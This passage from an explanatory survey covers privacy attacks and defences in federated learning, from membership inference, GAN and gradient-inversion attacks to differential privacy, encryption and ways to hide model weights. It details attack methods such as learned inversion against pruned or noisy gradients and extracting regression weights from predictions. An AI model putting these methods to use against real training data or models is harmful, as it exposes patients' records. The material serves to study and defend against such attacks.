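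Late rounds leaked more than early ones. With AlexNet, the server's membership inference was 57.4% accurate using five rounds from the first 25 and 85.1% accurate using five between rounds 100 and 300. A client that joins late to avoid reconstruction may therefore be more exposed to membership inference. Clients are less exposed to each other when more of them take part. A curious client was right 89.0% of the time with two participants and 67.2% with five. Later attacks get more from the same exchanges. FedMIA, for example, combines all clients' updates instead of using only the target's, according to *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026).

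The accuracy figures overstate what an attacker could do in practice, for two reasons. In the federated tests, the attacker trained its network on half of the target's records, which it already knew to be members. Outside the tests, members are rarely half of the people an attacker might ask about. Suppose one person in 100 is a member and the attacker is right 66% of the time about members and non-members alike. Among 10,000 people, it would correctly flag 66 members and wrongly flag 3,366 others, so fewer than 2% of its positive answers would be right. An insurer could do little with those answers unless the attack were much more reliable for some people than for others.

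### A face that belongs to nobody's photograph

*Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) showed that a client can generate typical examples of a class that only another client holds. The attack uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network draws images and another judges how real they look. The shared model can act as the judge. If the victim has pictures of the digit 3, the attacker trains a generator to draw images that the shared model classifies as a 3.

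The attacker then adds these images to its own training data under a false label. To separate real 3s from the fakes, the shared model has to learn finer details of the 3s during the victim's training, which in turn improves the generator. Hitaj and colleagues also tried this with 41 participants, 40 of whom each held photographs of one person, while the attacker had no data. The attacker produced a recognisable face of the person it targeted, even when the clients added noise designed to hide individual records.

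The attack produces invented examples that resemble the victim's data, but it doesn't recover any photograph the victim holds. Hitaj and colleagues compare it to a police artist who draws a suspect from a witness's description, and they concede that the results "may or may not be regarded as privacy violations". If the victim's device holds ordinary medical records, the attacker gets invented patients and learns little. If all the patients have cancer, the invented ones will too, which may reveal something about the real ones.

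Melis and colleagues argue that such results show only that machine learning works as it should. A classifier has to capture what its classes look like, and all pictures of a 9 resemble one another. When they ran the GAN attack on a gender classifier, it produced a generic woman's face, which did not reveal whether any particular woman was in the data. They also point out that the attack needs one participant to hold all the examples of a class, and say they know of no planned use of the technology where one would.

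Melis and colleagues are right about digits and gender, but their argument is weaker when each class is a person. If phones trained a shared model to recognise their owners, each class would be one owner's face, and only that owner's phone would hold examples of it. An attacker's picture of an owner would still invade their privacy, even if it matched none of their photographs exactly.

### Facts about Alice and facts about people

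Nasr and colleagues define leakage as whatever an attacker can learn about the training data from a model but couldn't learn from other models trained on different data of the same kind. By this definition, the GAN's picture of Alice reveals nothing about a particular photograph, because a model trained on other photographs of her would give much the same picture. A model trained without any photographs of her would not, so whether the attack counts as a leak depends on whether the comparison leaves out one record or everything about one person.

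Some things can be inferred about a person even when their data are left out. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a smoker, Mr S. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows he smokes can conclude that his risk is higher. The studies did not violate his privacy, because that conclusion does not depend on his having taken part. The paper was a reply to critics of the US census, who had shown that they could still predict voters' ethnicity from names and addresses after the Census Bureau added privacy protection to its data. It argues that the prediction rests on a general pattern, and that a person who moves house gets a different prediction.

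Part of what Diana and colleagues measured does not depend on whether a person participated, since anyone can use a model that links income to gender to guess the gender of someone who never took part. The gain from the client's own best model reflects participants' data, because it depends on how closely that model fits the client's records. The accents that Al-Ali and colleagues detected are also facts about participants, because the server infers each one from an update computed from the speaker's own voice.

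General inferences can still harm people, for example if an insurer uses one to charge Mr S more. But he would pay more whether or not the study included his record, so hiding updates or leaving it out of the data would not help him.

### What the finished model remembers

Far more people may have access to a finished model than see an update. In a study published in *Nature* in June 2026, Moritz Knolle, Daniel Rückert and colleagues examined how much medical models reveal about individual patients. According to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, they tested models trained on seven clinical datasets, including 21,799 heart recordings and 377,110 chest X-rays.

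An attacker can test whether a record was in the training data by comparing the predictions of two models. A model usually becomes more confident about a record after training on it, so the attacker runs the record through the target model and through their own model, which wasn't trained on it. If the target gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.97 and the attacker's model gives 0.70, the record was probably in the training data. This is close to Nasr and colleagues' definition of leakage, because the attacker's model represents what an attacker could learn without that patient's record.

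Earlier studies had found that such attacks did no better than chance against medical models, but those studies reported averages over all patients. Suppose an attacker is certain about 10 patients out of 1,000 and guesses about the other 990. Its average accuracy is 50.5%, close to chance, even though ten patients are exposed. Knolle's team measured the risk for each patient separately. The attack failed for a large share of the data but linked some patients to a model with almost 100% certainty, according to *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), an announcement from the Technical University of Munich, where Knolle and Rückert work.

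Patients from groups with few members in the data were over-represented among the 1% at highest risk. These groups include people with rare diseases, people from racial minorities and people of the less common gender in a dataset, according to Nature Asia. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) attributes part of the pattern to group size. A model can learn a common kind of patient from many examples, but it may have to fit an unusual one individually. The speech results were similar, since the least familiar accents were the easiest to detect. Larger models also put more patients at high risk, which is a concern because the field keeps building larger ones.

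To test whether a patient's record was used to train a model, an attacker needs access to the model, a copy of the record and a comparison model trained on the same type of data. What the attacker learns beyond the record itself depends on the dataset. Ben Glocker, one of the researchers, told Ntumba, who wrote about the study for Imperial College London, that membership may reveal little if the model was trained on a broad population. But if a routine blood test was used to train a model for cancer immunotherapy, the patient very probably has cancer, which the test alone would not show.

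Knolle's team attacked finished models, not updates from federated rounds. The same comparison would work on a model trained jointly by several hospitals, though averaging might lower the risk somewhat, as it seems to have done for Nasr and colleagues' hospital records. Keeping the data in each hospital would not remove the risk, since the finished model still learns from every patient.

Language models can also reproduce text memorised from their training data. To extract it, an attacker has the model generate a lot of text and picks out the passages to which the model assigns a much higher probability than a second model does. According to *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of healthcare uses, this memorisation occurs even in models that aren't overfitted, meaning that they do well on new text too. Rare and unique passages are the most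 likely to be reproduced, and medical notes contain many of them.

Memorisation may harm patients even if nobody attacks the model. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) builds on Knolle's work and reports that training on a patient's old records also shifts the model's predictions for that patient's later ones, even when their health has changed. A model that partly recognises the patient instead of the disease could, for example, keep diagnosing an illness the patient no longer has. The researchers warn that people who donate their data could be misdiagnosed as a result.

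## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it cost?

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update, but the sum and the finished model can still reveal whether Mr Berg's record was in the data. Differential privacy, introduced by Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues in 2006, limits this leak by ensuring that one person's data barely changes the result.

### The definition

Picture two datasets that are identical except that only one contains Mr Berg's record. Training involves chance, so each dataset could produce many different models. Under differential privacy, every outcome must be almost as likely with one dataset as with the other. In the notation of Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of outcomes,

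P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S] + δ

The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much one record can affect the outcome, and a smaller ε gives more protection. Mr Berg's record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely with an ε of 1, and about 3,000 times as likely with an ε of 8. δ (delta) allows for a small chance that this limit fails. It should be below one over the number of records, because a procedure that published one random record out of 1,000 would satisfy the definition with a δ of 0.001.

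Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that Mr Berg is in the data. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, studying the model can raise that to at most 2.7%. If ε is 8, the limit is 97%. No calculation the insurer later does on the model can weaken this guarantee.

Budgets add up. Two results with an ε of 1 and 2 from the same data cost at most 3 together, and training produces a result in every round. Simple addition exaggerates the total, so researchers often use a related measure, zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). It tracks the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier an outcome is with Mr Berg's record than without it. Differential privacy with a δ of 0 caps this loss for every outcome. zCDP limits its average size and spread through one number, ρ (rho). In the definition that Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) use in *Reconstructing Training Data with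 Informed Adversaries*, every α above 1 must satisfy

average of e^((α − 1) × privacy loss) ≤ e^((α − 1) × α × ρ)

A bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ meets this limit exactly. The ρ values of successive rounds simply add up, and a standard formula converts the total back into a budget:

ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ))

### Clip, add up, add noise

The usual way to train with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. Each step goes like this:

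1. Compute each contribution separately, for example the gradient from each record.
2. Clip it: if it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped contributions.
4. Add random noise from a bell curve to every entry of the sum. Its standard deviation is σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.

Clipping with a limit C of 1 shortens a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8). Any one contribution can then change the sum by at most C, so a fixed amount of noise is enough to cover anyone's contribution. The noise is necessary because clipping alone hides nothing. If every contribution takes part in every step, each step adds 1 / (2σ²) to ρ, which is 0.125 for a σ of 2.

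The guarantee covers whatever counts as one contribution. If hospital A clips the gradient of each scan, that is one scan. Clipping each client's complete update extends the guarantee to everything that client holds. This client-level guarantee suits large groups of phones but not three hospitals. If no update is longer than 1, hiding a whole hospital's contribution with noise of 2 in the sum would leave noise of 0.67 in the average.

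A patient with several scans has a weaker guarantee than each scan does. With a δ of 0, five scans with an ε of 1 each give the patient an ε of 5. In *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) trained models on a dataset that included several images from some patients. They could not tell which images came from the same patient, so they could only calculate the guarantee per image, and they warn that the protection per patient may be much weaker.

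### Who adds the noise?

Suppose 1,000 clients each clip their update to a maximum length of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. In the central version, the server adds the noise once, to the sum. The noise in each entry of the average then has a standard deviation of 2 / 1,000 = 0.002.

In the local version, each of the 1,000 clients adds noise of 2 before sending its update. The random amounts partly cancel, so their sum is about 2 × √1,000, or 63. Dividing by 1,000 leaves noise of 0.063 in the average, about 32 times as much as in the central version. Matching the accuracy of 1,000 clients with central noise would take a million clients with local noise.

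The central version protects clients from each other and from users of the finished model, but clients have to trust the server, which sees their updates before adding the noise. The local version protects them from the server too. Secure aggregation allows a compromise. Each client adds noise of only 0.063, which would hardly protect its update if the server could see it. But the server sees only the sum, where the combined noise is 2. The protection weakens if clients drop out or cheat. If only half of them add noise, the total falls to 1.4.

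Even the central version adds a lot of noise to a large model. With a million weights, noise of 0.002 per weight has a length of about 2, while the average of the clipped updates has a length of at most 1. Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction every round, while the updates tend to point the same way from round to round.

### How a loose budget can still stop reconstruction

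A membership test has to settle one yes-or-no question, but a reconstruction attack has to find out much more. Balle and colleagues turned this difference into a formula. Let κ (kappa) be the attacker's chance of guessing the record well enough before seeing any result of the training. For differential privacy with a δ of 0, they prove that

chance of success after seeing the result ≤ κ × e^ε

Hayes and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car, where the attacker wants the four digits on the number plate. There are 10,000 possibilities, so κ is 0.0001. With an ε of 1, the chance of success is at most 0.027%. With an ε of 8 it could be 30%, and with an ε of 10 the formula gives no protection. For zCDP the corresponding limit, which applies while ρ is below ln(1/κ), is

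chance of success ≤ e^(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²)

The table applies this to the 1,000 clients with central noise, assuming all of them join every round and the attacker knows the updates of all the other clients. The membership column shows how often the best possible test would be right if half of the tested clients were members.

| Rounds | ρ | ε, with δ = 0.00001 | Membership test | Limit for a four-digit number | Limit for 100 random bits |
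|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 60% | 0.08% | Under 1 in 10²⁷ |
| 10 | 1.25 | 8.8 | 79% | 2.5% | Under 1 in 10²² |
| 100 | 12.5 | 36 | 99% | None | About 1 in 9 billion |

After 100 rounds, an attacker could be almost certain that a client took part but would still have practically no chance of recovering 100 unknown bits. A photograph usually contains far more than 100 bits that an attacker can't predict. Balle and colleagues prove more generally that if the attacker knows nothing about a record except a limit on its size, the chance of a close reconstruction becomes negligible for records with many values, as long as ε grows more slowly than the number of values.

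This protection depends on the attacker knowing little about the data beforehand. If the attacker has narrowed the possibilities to ten images, κ is 0.1 and the limit disappears after 19 rounds. A diagnosis with two possible values is as easy to guess as membership, so a loose budget doesn't protect it.

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) proves how large the error of a reconstruction must be. Hayes and colleagues quote one of its results as a minimum average squared pixel error of 1 / (4 × (e^ε − 1)). When ε is 8, that allows a typical error of less than 1% of the brightness range, which is nearly a perfect copy. Hayes and colleagues' own attack on single images was far less accurate at that ε. It began to work well only when ε was between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10 photographs. The 2022 results also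 assume that the attacker has no prior idea of what the data look like. The paper acknowledges that real attackers do have some idea, for example that photographs tend to be smooth.

Hayes and colleagues then derived a tighter limit directly from the settings of DP-SGD. To test it, they gave an attacker every noisy gradient, all the other training records and ten candidates for the missing one. The attacker compared each candidate's gradient with the noisy ones and picked the best match. On CIFAR-10, its success rate nearly reached the limit, so no attacker with the same information could do much better.

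They also found that ε alone doesn't determine the risk. They trained for 100 steps with ε fixed at 4, varying the share of the data used in each step and adjusting the noise to keep ε the same. The limit on an attacker's chance of picking the right candidate was 20% when each step used about 1% of the records, and 35% when each step used 99%. A hospital that reports only its ε therefore leaves out information a patient would need to judge the risk.

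### Medical images with almost no noise

Ziller and colleagues compared these theoretical limits with an actual attack. They trained models on 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, on about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, and on 131 CT scans in which the model had to outline liver tumours. For the first two datasets, the score in the table is a correlation, with 0% for chance and 100% for perfect. For the tumours, it is the overlap between the predicted and real outlines.

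| Data | ε | Score | Theoretical worst case: images recovered | Actual attack: images recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million scans | 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0% |
| | 32 | 70.0% | 13% | 0% |
| | 10¹² | 70.8% | 100% | 0% |
| | No noise | 71.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Skin lesions | 8 | 37.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| | 20 | 42.8% | 22% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | 52.0% | 100% | 0% |
| | No noise | 51.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Liver tumours | 8 | 3.0% | 18% | 0% |
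| | 20 | 5.6% | 74% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | 29.7% | 100% | 0% |
| | No noise | 28.4% | 100% | 100% |

The worst case assumes an attacker who already has the image and only needs to recognise it. Ziller and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because such an attacker has nothing left to steal. If the attacker doesn't have the image but can reconstruct it perfectly and only has to decide whether the result is real, the limit for skin lesions at an ε of 20 drops from 22% to 0.8%.

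In the actual attack, a malicious server chose the network and made clients send the gradient of one image at a time. Without noise, the attack recovered nearly every image. An ε of a billion was enough to stop it and did not measurably reduce the accuracy of the skin and liver models. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is "negligent".

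An ε of a billion guarantees practically nothing, though, so the protection rests on the failure of particular attacks. Ziller and colleagues also counted an image as recovered only if its SSIM was above 80%, and an image below that threshold may still be recognisable. They acknowledge that better attacks could come closer to the theoretical worst case, and they warn against treating their results as permission to use any budget. Their advice makes sense for a hospital that would otherwise use no noise, but it gives less reason to loosen a budget that is already tight.

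### Attackers who train on the defence

Many developers look for a less demanding defence than DP-SGD. They send only the largest entries of the gradient (pruning), send only the sign of each entry (sign compression), or add a little noise without calculating a privacy budget. These methods stopped the early reconstruction attacks, which searched for an image with the same gradient as the one the client sent, because altering the gradient makes that search harder.

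*Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adapts the attack to the defence. The server has the model's weights and knows which defence the clients use. It computes gradients for other images, applies the same defence to those gradients, and trains a small neural network to turn the results back into images, so the network learns to compensate for the defence. Training took about an hour and a half on a consumer graphics card.

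Wu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with two small networks and gradients from one or four images. They defended the gradients by keeping only the largest 1% of entries, keeping only the signs, or adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Against all three defences, the older attacks had an average squared pixel error of around 0.1 or more, so a typical pixel was wrong by about a third of the brightness range. The new attack did significantly better against each defence, with an error as low as 0.012 against noise, or about a tenth of the range per pixel. Without any defence, one of the older attacks still did best.

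The test favoured the attacker in some ways. The attacker's training images came from the same collection as the clients' images, although Wu and colleagues report that the attack also works surprisingly well with images from elsewhere. The networks had at most 270,000 weights. Still, the results weaken the case for compression as a defence. Du and colleagues had found that rounding each gradient entry to 2 bits stopped the strongest attacks they tried, but sign compression, which keeps only 1 bit, failed against an attacker who had trained on sign-compressed gradients.

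A newer attack removes the noise with a diffusion model. Meng, Huang and colleagues, in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, use one trained on faces. At each step of generating a picture, they nudge it towards one whose gradient matches the noisy gradient from the client. They tested this on faces 256 pixels wide and a small image network:

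| Standard deviation of the noise | PSNR of the reconstruction |
|---|---|
| None | 41.1 dB |
| 0.01 | 28.0 dB |
| 0.03 | 24.1 dB |
| 0.1 | 15.0 dB |
| 0.3 | 9.0 dB |

At a noise level of 0.1, the attack was only 1.1 dB better than the best older one. The results with noise were also measured when the reconstructed picture was closest to the original. After that, the picture drifts towards one that fits the noise, and an attacker without the original wouldn't know when to stop. Even without noise, the score fell from 41.1 dB for one image to 12.1 dB for a batch of eight, and the attack reached only 10.8 dB on a single face against ResNet-18. Light noise therefore fails against this attack mainly in the conditions where updates leak most anyway.

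Noise can also hide how many images a client used, which an attacker can often work out from a gradient without noise. But the attacker doesn't always need the exact number. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, tested attacks without noise on a small fully connected network. Attackers who assumed 32 images when there were 16 often recovered better pictures than attackers who knew the right number, because the extra guesses gave them more chances to find each image. The score counted only the best 16 results, so the comparison depends on the attacker being able to spot and discard the failures.

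Light noise and DP-SGD use the same kind of randomness in different amounts. Even if a client clipped its gradient to a length of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would give a ρ of 50 in a single step, which is an ε of about 98. The theoretical limits on reconstruction hold for any calculation on the noisy result, so they cover attackers who denoise or train on defended gradients. Pruning and sign compression have no such limit, so a client using them has to rely on nobody having found the right attack yet.

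### Swedish health records: noise against encryption

Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, compared noise with encryption on nationwide Swedish health data. The models used ten facts about each person, such as age, diabetes and medication, to predict who would have a heart attack or heart failure within four years. The data covered 660,427 people, about 6% of whom had such an event. The researchers divided them into four groups modelled on the populations of Stockholm and three other counties. Two of the four clients ran on the same platform as the server, and two companies hosted the others in separate clouds.

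The researchers trained a logistic regression with 11 weights and a small neural network with 66, for 250 rounds. One version used plain FedAvg, in another each client added local noise to its update, and in a third the clients encrypted their updates homomorphically. For comparison, they also trained both models on the pooled data. Sensitivity in the table is the share of people with an event whom the model correctly flagged.

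| Method | Network: AUC | Network: sensitivity | Network: run time | Regression: AUC | Regression: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 0.672 | 16.6% | 7 seconds | 0.670 | 20.5% |
| Plain FedAvg | 0.680 | 18.4% | 10.5 hours | 0.663 | 20.4% |
| Local noise | 0.657 | 7.9% | 17.4 hours | 0.623 | 1.8% |
| Encryption | 0.686 | 19.0% | 17.7 hours | 0.664 | 20.5% |

Encryption left accuracy unchanged, apart from small variations between runs. Noise lowered the neural network's AUC only slightly, but with noise the network found fewer than half as many of the people at risk, and the logistic regression found almost none. Sharma and colleagues conclude that encryption was the more practical choice for their purpose.

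The run times are harder to interpret. Encrypting and decrypting an update of the neural network took 0.02 seconds, or 5 seconds over 250 rounds, which can't explain a delay of seven hours. Adding noise to 66 numbers takes even less time, so something else must have slowed both the encrypted and the noisy versions, perhaps the shared cloud machines. For the logistic regression, all three federated versions took about 20 minutes. Message size may be a bigger problem for encryption, since an encrypted update of the neural network's 66 weights took up 5.4 megabytes.

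The study also doesn't show how well differential privacy can work. Each client clipped and perturbed its complete update, so the noise had to cover the combined influence of up to 418,000 people instead of one patient's. Clipping each patient's gradient would have needed far less noise at that scale. The total privacy budgets are also unclear, because the researchers report an ε of 1 for the neural network and 10,000 for the logistic regression but give no total for the 250 rounds. If the neural network used an ε of 1 in every round, simple addition would give a total of 250.

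Encryption and noise also protect against different things. Encryption hid the updates from the server, but *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* points out that the predictions of a model trained this way still reveal what it has learned. Sharma and colleagues left combining the two methods to future work.

### Who loses the most accuracy?

In other medical studies, noise usually reduces performance less. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues reviewed 74 of them in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2026) and found that models mostly stay close to their normal performance with an ε of about 10, particularly on images. In one study, the AUC for chest X-rays fell from 89.7% to 87.4% with an ε of 7.9 and to 84.0% with an ε of 0.5. The loss was larger for photographs of skin, where accuracy fell from 69% to 43% with an ε of 3.

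Starting from a pre-trained model often keeps a network accurate despite the noise added for privacy. In one of the reviewed studies, networks trained with noise from scratch learned nothing useful, while pre-trained ones stayed accurate. Ziller and colleagues trained from scratch because pre-training on the usual photographs helps little with medical images, and pre-training on other patients' scans could leak those scans instead.

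Small datasets lose the most accuracy, as the liver scans showed, and so can small groups within a large dataset. Suppose 500 patients in a batch have a common form of a disease and five have a rare one. With a clipping limit of 1, the five can move the sum of the gradients by at most 5, against noise of 2, while the 500 can move it by up to 500. Clipping also tends to shorten the rare patients' gradients more, because the model makes larger errors on them and so their gradients are longer to begin with.

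These are often the same people Knolle's team found most exposed to membership tests. If a hospital adds noise to protect them, its model may diagnose them less accurately.

How often this happens is unclear. Mohammadi and colleagues found only five studies that checked how noise affected different groups, and the results varied. In a study of speech disorders, noise harmed some age groups more than others. In another study, accuracy on patients from other hospitals hardly changed when ε was between about 1 and 10. Federated studies often don't report the privacy budget or how it was calculated, so it's hard to tell how much privacy was gained in exchange for the lost accuracy.

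### What the noise leaves exposed

Differential privacy protects individual contributions, but an attacker may want to learn something that many contributions reveal together. If 30% of a hospital's patients have HIV, removing one record hardly changes that share, so a guarantee for single records doesn't hide it. Similarly, a phone owner's accent shows in every sentence they speak, so hiding one sentence would not hide the accent. Noise that covers the phone's complete update would hide it.

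Differential privacy also doesn't protect the model as an asset. Clients can still copy the weights, and the less the noise reduces accuracy, the more valuable that copy is.

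## Why protect the model itself, and can it be hidden from those who train it?

How much it matters that clients can copy the weights depends on who owns the model. Three hospitals that train a pneumonia detector together all expect to use it, so they have little reason to hide it from each other. *Enhancing Model Privacy in Federated Learning with Random Masking and Quantization* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a different case, in which an internet company has spent heavily on a large language model and several hospitals help train it on medical records. The hospitals want to keep the records from the company, and the company wants to keep the model from the hospitals.

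The three arguments for hiding a model are that it carries information about its training data, that attackers use it as a tool, and that it is worth money.

### Information in the weights and in the answers

A finished model can reveal who was in its training data, and a language model can repeat passages from that data. *POSEIDON* (Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2020) concludes that encrypting the updates sent to the server is not enough. If clients decrypt the new global model before the next round, they can infer facts about each other's data from its weights.

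Hiding the weights closes that route, but a useful model must still give answers, and those can leak information about patients. Knolle's team inferred which patients' data had been used to train medical models by looking only at the probabilities the models gave. Sav and colleagues exclude membership inference through predictions from the attacks their system protects against. An operator can make this inference harder by returning a diagnosis without its probability, but only adding noise during training limits how much any answer depends on one patient.

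The answers can also give away the weights. The logistic regression that Sharma and colleagues trained on Swedish health data has 11 weights, one for each of ten facts about a person and one constant. For a model of this kind,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

where p is the predicted probability. Anyone who gets the exact p for 11 suitably different patients has 11 equations with 11 unknowns and can solve for every weight. A network with millions of weights takes far more questions, and the attacker usually ends up with a close imitation instead of a copy.

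### Which attacks need the weights?

Hiding the weights from clients stops them from matching gradients or subtracting one global model from the next, but it does not protect against a server that knows the model.

Some attacks work without the weights. Anyone who obtains a raw update can use the embedding gradient to list the words in the training text. If the update comes from a model with a fully connected layer that processed a single example, they can also recover that layer's input by division.

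Hiding the weights also achieves little if clients fine-tune a public model, because anyone can download the starting weights. Petrov and colleagues' text attack still worked after 40 local steps because the embeddings had barely changed. For the first few rounds, a downloaded copy would probably be close enough for such an attack.

### A model that somebody paid for

The server often belongs to a company that pays clients to help train a model for its prediction service, according to *Efficiently Achieving Secure Model Training and Secure Aggregation to Ensure Bidirectional Privacy-Preservation* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2024). A client that kept the weights could set up a rival service. Access to a model can also be what clients get in return for helping to train it. Through TuneLab, a platform described in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, the drug company Eli Lilly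 lets other companies use some of its machine-learning tools and, in return, trains the tools on their data.

A copy of the model also helps an attacker sabotage it. Maity and Chakrabarti (2025), in *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks*, warn that someone who has the weights could use them to prepare poisoned updates, which are meant to damage the shared model. The attacker can test these updates privately before submitting them, or search for inputs that the model gets wrong.

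Maity and Chakrabarti also show that the form of a client's update affects how easily an eavesdropper can steal its model. An eavesdropper who captures complete weights has the model. If the client sends only the change from the weights it received, the eavesdropper learns, for example, that a weight fell by 0.020, but not that it fell from 0.500 to 0.480. They prove that this gives some protection even if the eavesdropper captures every upload, but only if the eavesdropper can't read the server's messages to the client. Sending only the change doesn't hide anything from the server.

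The commercial argument is strongest when one party owns the model and others supply the data. It is weak when the clients own the model jointly, or when most of its value lies in a public model that they have adjusted only slightly.

### Training on encrypted weights

POSEIDON, the system by Sav and colleagues, hides the model from everyone, including the clients that train it. It uses homomorphic encryption with a secret key that exists only in pieces, one for each party. A round goes like this:

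1. Each client receives the encrypted weights.
2. It trains on its own readable data, multiplying and adding encrypted numbers. For a patient aged 60 and an encrypted weight w, it can compute an encrypted 60 × w without learning w.
3. It sends back an encrypted gradient.
4. One party adds up the gradients and updates the encrypted weights.

An encrypted value can be multiplied only a limited number of times before the parties have to refresh it together. They also can't run ReLU directly, because it requires checking whether an encrypted value is positive. Sav and colleagues replace it with a smooth function that needs only additions and multiplications.

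In POSEIDON, nobody can decrypt the data or the model unless all the parties cooperate. Even if nine out of ten parties collude, they can't read the tenth party's data or the model, as long as everyone follows the protocol. The table compares POSEIDON's accuracy with that of ordinary training on pooled data and of one party training alone.

| Task | Parties | Training time | POSEIDON | Pooled data | One party alone |
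|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 1.5 hours | 89.9% | 92.1% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 185 hours | 61.1% | 63.6% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 1,404 hours | 41.1% | 43.6% | 8.2% |

Sav and colleagues extrapolated the times for the two photograph collections from shorter runs and simulated the accuracy. Encryption lowered accuracy by only two or three percentage points, and training together gave the parties much higher accuracy than training alone. But the networks had to be tiny. An ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 95% on CIFAR-10, so there is little reason to steal a model that parties can train this way in a week.

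Much of the training time comes from keeping each party's data local and trusting no one else. FALCON, a system in which three outside servers compute on split data, trained a digit-recognition network in 34 minutes, while POSEIDON took 73 hours for a similar one. But FALCON requires a majority of its servers to be honest, and every party has to send out its data in split form.

*FuSeFL* (Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, 2025) splits both the model and the data between pairs of clients. Suppose the numbers wrap round at 100, like the masks in secure aggregation. A weight of 42 can become 77 for one client and 65 for the other, because 77 + 65 = 142, which wraps round to 42. Each number looks random by itself. The partners compute on their halves, exchanging only masked numbers, and each sends its half of the result to a different server. The servers average the halves without putting them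 together.

Three small networks trained with the more accurate version of FuSeFL were 97.2% to 99.2% accurate on handwritten digits. With 16,000 clients, training was up to 13 times faster than with an older secure training system. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini compared FuSeFL only with other secure systems, so its overhead relative to ordinary federated learning is unknown.

FuSeFL's secrecy depends on the partners not finding each other, because together they could add their halves and read the whole model and both datasets. One trusted server therefore pairs the clients and passes on their messages anonymously. That may work for thousands of phones, but in a group of four hospitals, each would have a one-in-three chance of guessing its partner.

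Hiding the model also makes it harder to use. In POSEIDON, a hospital can encrypt a patient's data and get an encrypted prediction, which took 0.38 seconds for a handwritten digit, but all the parties must then help convert the prediction so that the hospital can read it. The hospital could not get a diagnosis if another party were offline or had left. The parties could decrypt the finished model instead, but then each of them would have a copy.

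### Sending clients a damaged copy

Letting clients train on a worse version of the model takes far fewer resources. In FedQSN, the method by Xu and colleagues, the server degrades the model in three ways before sending it. It sets some columns of every large weight matrix to zero, the same ones for all clients throughout training. In each round, it also sets other columns to zero at random for each client and scales up the rest to compensate. It then rounds the remaining weights to a few bits. With 2 bits, each weight becomes either zero or plus or minus the largest absolute value in its block, so weights of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2 become 0.8, 0.8 and 0.

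Clients train this stand-in and return their changes, which the server applies to its own version. At the end, the server fills the permanently missing columns with their original, untrained weights.

Xu and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 Medium to describe restaurants from tables of facts. They scored the text by BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written descriptions from 0 to 100. Ordinary FedAvg scored 56.4. In each test, the server hid 10% of the columns permanently and another 10% in each round.

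| Bits per weight | Owner's model | Clients' stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 52.1 | 24.7 |
| 3 | 54.2 | 41.6 |
| 4 | 55.0 | 48.2 |

Clients need a reasonably good stand-in to compute useful updates, and a stand-in that good is worth stealing. With 4 bits, the owner loses little quality, but clients get a model almost as good as the owner's. With 1 bit, the stand-in is worthless, but the owner's model suffers too. The 2-bit setting is a weaker compromise than it looks, because the stand-in scored 40.0 and 46.4 in two other tests with the same settings. The score of 40.0 came from a test in which all five clients took part in every round, as hospitals usually would.

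The gap in scores also measures only how well the stand-in works when a client uses it unchanged. A thief could train it further on more data. A client that joins every round could also combine its copies, since the temporary gaps fall in different places each time. After three rounds, only about one in 1,000 of the columns outside the permanent mask would still be missing. Combining copies would not fill the permanent gaps, but a thief could fill them as the server does if the starting model is public, as GPT-2 is. The rounding would be harder to undo.

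### Disguising the weights

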